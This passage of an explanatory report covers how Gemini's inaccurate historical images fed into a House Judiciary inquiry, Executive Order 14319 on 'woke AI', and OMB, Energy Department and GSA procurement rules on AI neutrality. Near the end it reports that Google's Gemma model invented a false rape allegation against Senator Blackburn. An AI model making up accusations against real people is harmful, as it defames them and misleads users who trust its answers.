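Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, thought Alphabet had conceded too much. On 30 October he wrote to YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, that Donovan's account "reads like a coerced confession" (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2025). He contrasted it with the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees, who could have been prosecuted for lying to Congress. None of them, he wrote, had described coercion or undue pressure from the Biden administration.

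Raskin quoted six of the interviews. A vice president of product management answered "No" when asked whether they had heard of any official pressuring them or their team to do their job in a specific way. A senior executive in Trust and Safety, the unit that enforces YouTube's rules, did not recall changing the policy on vaccines because of pressure from the administration. Another employee confirmed that YouTube had extended its COVID-19 rules to claims about vaccines in October 2020, when Trump was president. A further witness agreed that YouTube had already removed roughly 200,000 videos by then.

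The testimony supports Alphabet's claim of independence well, but it contradicts Donovan less than Raskin suggested. Donovan wrote that officials had pressed the company, while most of the quoted questions were about coercion, threats or changes of policy. Alphabet could have received insistent requests and turned them down. Several answers were no firmer than "Not that I can recall", and officials may have taken their complaints to other people. Donovan's account conflicts most clearly with the testimony of witnesses who recalled no pressure at all, though they could speak only for what they had seen or heard.

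Raskin suspected that the Trump administration had obtained the letter through a promise or a threat. Within days of sending it, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Raskin asked for the company's communications about both the letter and the settlement by 13 November, and invited Mohan to an interview. The timing justifies the question but doesn't show there was a bargain. Raskin did not ask about AI, and as a member of the minority he could not subpoena an answer.

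### Whether Jordan was applying pressure himself

In a related complaint, Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, argued that Jordan was using subpoenas to push YouTube to leave up content Jordan favoured, and that Alphabet had complied in the same letter in which it called such interference wrong. The First Amendment allows American officials to try to persuade a company to remove or keep speech, but forbids them to coerce it with threats.

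Jordan does not appear to have answered this directly. His general defence is that Congress needs the records to legislate. In a statement to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, he called the 6 March subpoena "critical to make lasting reforms protecting the First Amendment". This is a reasonable defence of the demand for documents, because Congress can ask what officials said to a company without telling the company what to publish.

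That argument is less convincing for the rest of what Jordan said. In the same statement, he praised companies such as Meta for apologising and changing their policies, and complained that Alphabet had "not taken similar steps". As chairman, he was criticising how Alphabet ran its business just after subpoenaing it. When YouTube agreed to readmit the banned creators, he called it "another victory in the fight against censorship".

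Reason (2025) sided with Jordan. Its writer rejected the defence that Biden's officials had made only suggestions and requests, because Congress was then considering many bills aimed at large technology companies, which gave a company reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The argument is good, but it also applies to Republicans. Cotton had warned that his colleagues would remember Gemini when Google wanted help on antitrust, and Hawley had responded to the episode by calling for repeal of Section 230.

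The letter on AI is less open to this criticism than the campaign over YouTube, because Jordan asked the sixteen companies for records and did not tell them how their models should respond.

### What remains of the inquiry

The committee's published work since then has mostly concerned foreign governments. On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies, including Alphabet, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, reminding them that the foreign-speech subpoenas were "continuing in nature" and so covered new messages as well as old ones. He had read reports that European Commission officials were moving their conversations to an encrypted app and setting messages to delete automatically. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the companies had by then produced thousands of internal documents and communications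 with European officials.

The committee does not appear to have published a comparable account of what it received in response to the AI letters. Its index has no title naming Gemini between January 2025 and late July 2026. Its only finding on the subject still seems to be the December 2024 staff report's conclusion that White House requests "may have caused" the inaccurate pictures.

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Both 2025 subpoenas to Alphabet, including the one Jordan called continuing, will lapse then unless the new majority reissues them. The AI letter has no legal force, and the committee will no longer have a Republican chairman who could follow it with a subpoena. The House will keep the documents Alphabet has already delivered.

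Democrats are unlikely to continue the inquiry in its current form. Raskin has been more interested in pressure from the Trump administration, and in June 2026 he questioned Alphabet about its removal of apps used to report the location of immigration officers. Raskin (2026) pointed out that Google Maps also lets drivers report the location of police. As chairman, he could demand the records about the Trump settlement that he could only request in 2025. He could also have the committee publish the interviews with YouTube staff, which he cited in his October letter as transcripts on file with the committee. Republicans could still send Alphabet letters about Gemini, but they would need Democratic votes to compel a reply.

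## How the episode entered federal purchasing rules

The Trump administration was already using the pictures to justify policy two weeks before Jordan's first subpoena of 2025. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at an international AI summit in Paris with four points, one of which was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias". As evidence, he said later in the speech that AI image generators had been "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and that American soldiers in the First World War were women (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Roll Call, 2025).

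Vance did not name Google, but he had attacked Gemini by name a year earlier, and his example of a Black George Washington is the one Senator Schmitt put to a Google executive. Vance called the episode ridiculous and promised that the administration would keep all AI systems developed in America free from ideological bias. He did not explain how, and he had just warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found the passage "a bit muddled" because Vance objected to the pictures while treating free speech as paramount.

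### The order's account of the pictures

President Trump narrowed the promise on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). He conceded that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, but thought it had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Trump's first example in the order was "one major AI model" that had changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Google, but the reference to Gemini is clear because pictures of these subjects spread on X in February 2024. According to the order, another model had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third had said that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Both examples resemble complaints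 that users made about Gemini in the same month, so the order may present one product's failures as those of three.

According to the order, the model drew the false pictures because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google agrees that it wanted diversity and that the pictures were wrong. But "prioritize" suggests that someone weighed accuracy against diversity and chose diversity, while Raghavan described a failure to anticipate historical prompts. "Trained" is doubtful too, because most of the outside evidence suggests that the app added words to users' requests. Trump cited no document for his version and left out the House committee's theory that the Biden White House had caused the failure.

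The order's broad definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". That would cover diversity tuning even for prompts with no historical subject, such as a request for a person walking a dog. Trump was therefore condemning both the mistake for which Google had apologised and the aim that Raghavan had defended.

### From principle to contract

The order requires language models that agencies buy to meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan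 or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

That exception makes the rule milder than its title suggests. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt, the standing written instructions a developer gives a model. A company could in theory keep a contested instruction if it told its customers about it. But a false picture of a 1943 German soldier would still fail the truthfulness requirement, even if the company had disclosed the instruction behind it.

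An executive order of this kind binds agencies and affects a company only through its contract. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies what those contracts had to contain. He issued the memo on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. When he restated the neutrality principle, he dropped the words "such as DEI".

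The memo required every new request for bids on a language model to include terms on the two principles. Agencies also had to add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than before extending a contract. By 11 March 2026, they had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

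Vendors must supply at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, its training or its data, of the kind developers often publish as a "model card";
- guidance for users;
- a channel for complaints about biased or false answers.

Most large developers already publish the first three. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, a description of what the filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. This list is close to what Knudsen and Jordan demanded from Google in 2024. If an agency had bought the Gemini app on these terms, its contracting officer could have asked for any written instruction for the language model to vary the people in pictures.

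Under the order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix a problem before the agency can terminate the contract, so one bad answer does not end it. If the agency then terminates, the vendor pays for removing the system. Vought told agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment so that they could terminate the contract if a vendor refused to correct an identified breach.

### The Energy Department's clause

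The Department of Energy put this into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to contracting officers dated 8 May, two months after the deadline. It applies when AI is a predominant part of a purchase. For now, it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

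Before asking for bids, officials assess how much harm the system could do and what testing it needs. Bidders must then submit a plan for finding and reducing bias. The winner signs a clause promising accurate, neutral answers. It also tests the system, rechecks its compliance every year, and warns the department of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality.

If the department bought an image tool for a history exhibit and the tool drew the wrong people as the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the department could send the vendor a written notice with a deadline. The vendor would have to correct the fault at its own expense, perhaps with the look-up step that Wan and colleagues tested. If the vendor failed to correct it, the department could withhold payment for the affected work, suspend the image feature, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation, or terminate the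 contract.

The Gemini images are an easy case under the clause. Political questions are harder, because a system's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", and a truthful model has to disadvantage viewpoints that are false. The clause also requires vendors to test for demographic bias. An image tool that drew every chief executive as a white man might fail that test, but the usual remedy is diversity tuning, which the executive order treats as DEI. A vendor could probably satisfy both the test and the order by using more representative training pictures, though the department does not say this explicitly.

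### Whether the rules would have covered Imagen 2

Trump's order applies to large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". Imagen 2 generated pictures, so the order's two principles would not have applied if an agency had bought it alone, even though its pictures were the order's first example.

Whether the order would cover the Gemini app is harder to decide because the app contained a language model. If that model rewrote users' requests, a component covered by the order helped cause the failure. A vendor could reply that the added words were an instruction to Imagen 2 and not a response to the user.

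Vought's memo requires agencies to ask about language models built into other products. When agencies buy image generators, they must use the memo's guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to demand, and they may choose to apply its full requirements. The Energy Department's clause goes further because it covers "AI Systems" as well as language models, and the department counts image generators as a form of generative AI.

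The Gemini pictures were persuasive because anyone could compare a Viking or a Founding Father with the historical record. Many of the political questions people ask chatbots have no such record to check the answers against, yet the neutrality principle has to govern those answers.

### The argument over neutrality

Companies and campaigners had this argument mostly over a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government. The first draft, published in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was meant to go into all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term broad enough to include image generators. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, that draft required contractors to make "commercial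 efforts" to comply with the principles. The June revision required them to "ensure" compliance. It no longer named DEI. According to the law firm Venable (2026), however, it banned contractors from introducing ideological judgments through the choice of training data, further training or system prompts.

The case for such rules is that the government, like any customer, may insist on accurate products. Some critics accept part of this. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias" (*‘Hallelujah’*, Will, 2026). There is also some evidence that AI models lean politically. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports, describes a Washington Post test on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them.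 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 percent of the time, gave both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning view.

An agency that wants nonpartisan tools has reason to worry about those figures, but they do not show that the answers were wrong. Where the evidence favours one side, an answer midway between the two is less accurate, and the order also requires accuracy.

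McSherry objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", which would let officials reject a company by calling its views ideological. Many contractors resell or build on models that other companies developed, and a contractors' coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out that language models give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort, according to 商傳媒.

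Vought's memo suggests testing models with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, such as requests for a joke about a Democrat and a joke about a Republican. If the model refuses only one, the buyer has found a difference in treatment without having to define neutrality. The 2024 requests for images of a white couple and a Chinese couple amounted to a similar pair. The method works less well on questions of fact, because two politicians may deserve different answers.

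Another worry is that companies will change their models for all customers, not just the government. The order requires agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and that wording covers training. Because training a model is expensive, a developer might prefer one compliant model to two. However, developers can give government customers a separate system prompt and filters, and Vought's memo lists such controls among the things an agency may ask about.

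If federal terms did shape the public versions, Republicans would look inconsistent, because Jordan's committee calls that kind of pressure AI censorship. Trump's best defence is that his conditions are public, apply to purchases, and leave a company free to sell elsewhere. That defence has some support in American law, since the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may set conditions on a programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The ruling would be hard to apply to a company that changed its public chatbot merely to avoid the cost of running two versions.

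### Revision and enforcement in 2026

GSA conceded much of this in the autumn. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", which is close to the standard the software companies had requested. The June draft, like Trump's order, had specified *historical* accuracy, so the revision also removed the word that most clearly recalled the Gemini pictures.

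According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause takes effect on 19 October and covers language models and products, such as chatbots, that include them as a material feature. An image generator sold alone would now probably fall outside it. GSA also set a cap of 25 percent of the affected order on what a contractor must pay for removing a system after termination.

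Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", suspend their use at any time, and request documents tied to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this left officials "a little bit of room" to compel vendors to act, though much less than the earlier drafts had.

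"Reasonable efforts" does not seem to satisfy an order under which agencies must require compliance. Other departments have stayed closer to Trump's text. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told buyers they must follow the White House directives and gave them model wording for bids and contracts. A company selling the same chatbot to several departments may therefore face different duties in each.

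By early December 2026, no agency appeared to have announced that it had ended a contract over a breach of the principles. The closest thing to a punishment came when Trump called Anthropic "woke" and for a time ordered agencies to stop using its products, 商傳媒 reported, but that dispute was over the company's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI.

Google does not seem to have lost federal business over the pictures or the rules. In mid-2026 FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude under discount agreements that GSA had negotiated. Those agreements were about to expire, so the report is better evidence of how widely staff used Gemini than of Google's future earnings from it.

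### Bailey's and Blackburn's complaints

Republicans have since made other complaints about Google's AI, though the errors they allege are less clear than those of February 2024. In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed his order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had placed Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called such answers misleading, citing Trump's support for Israel, and demanded internal records on how the companies' systems produced them. He also suggested that the companies might lose their Section 230 protection.

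A ranking of presidents is an opinion. Facts bear on it, but no record could settle it as a Senate roll settles who served in the 1800s. The neutrality principle would favour either declining to rank them or explaining the competing views. But a state official who threatens a company's legal protection because a chatbot ranked his party's president last is also applying the kind of pressure that Jordan was investigating.

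In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Pichai that Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download, had generated a false rape allegation against her when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. The answer dated the supposed events to a 1987 state senate campaign, but she ran for that office in 1998. Blackburn called the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through other channels. The company said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions and that invented answers were a known problem with such models.

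The answer plainly fails a test of truthfulness. The evidence of political bias is weaker, because language models also falsely accuse people with no political role of crimes. Blackburn cited one other case, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google over false statements generated by its models. Establishing a pattern would require asking Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties and comparing how often it made up an accusation against each party's members.
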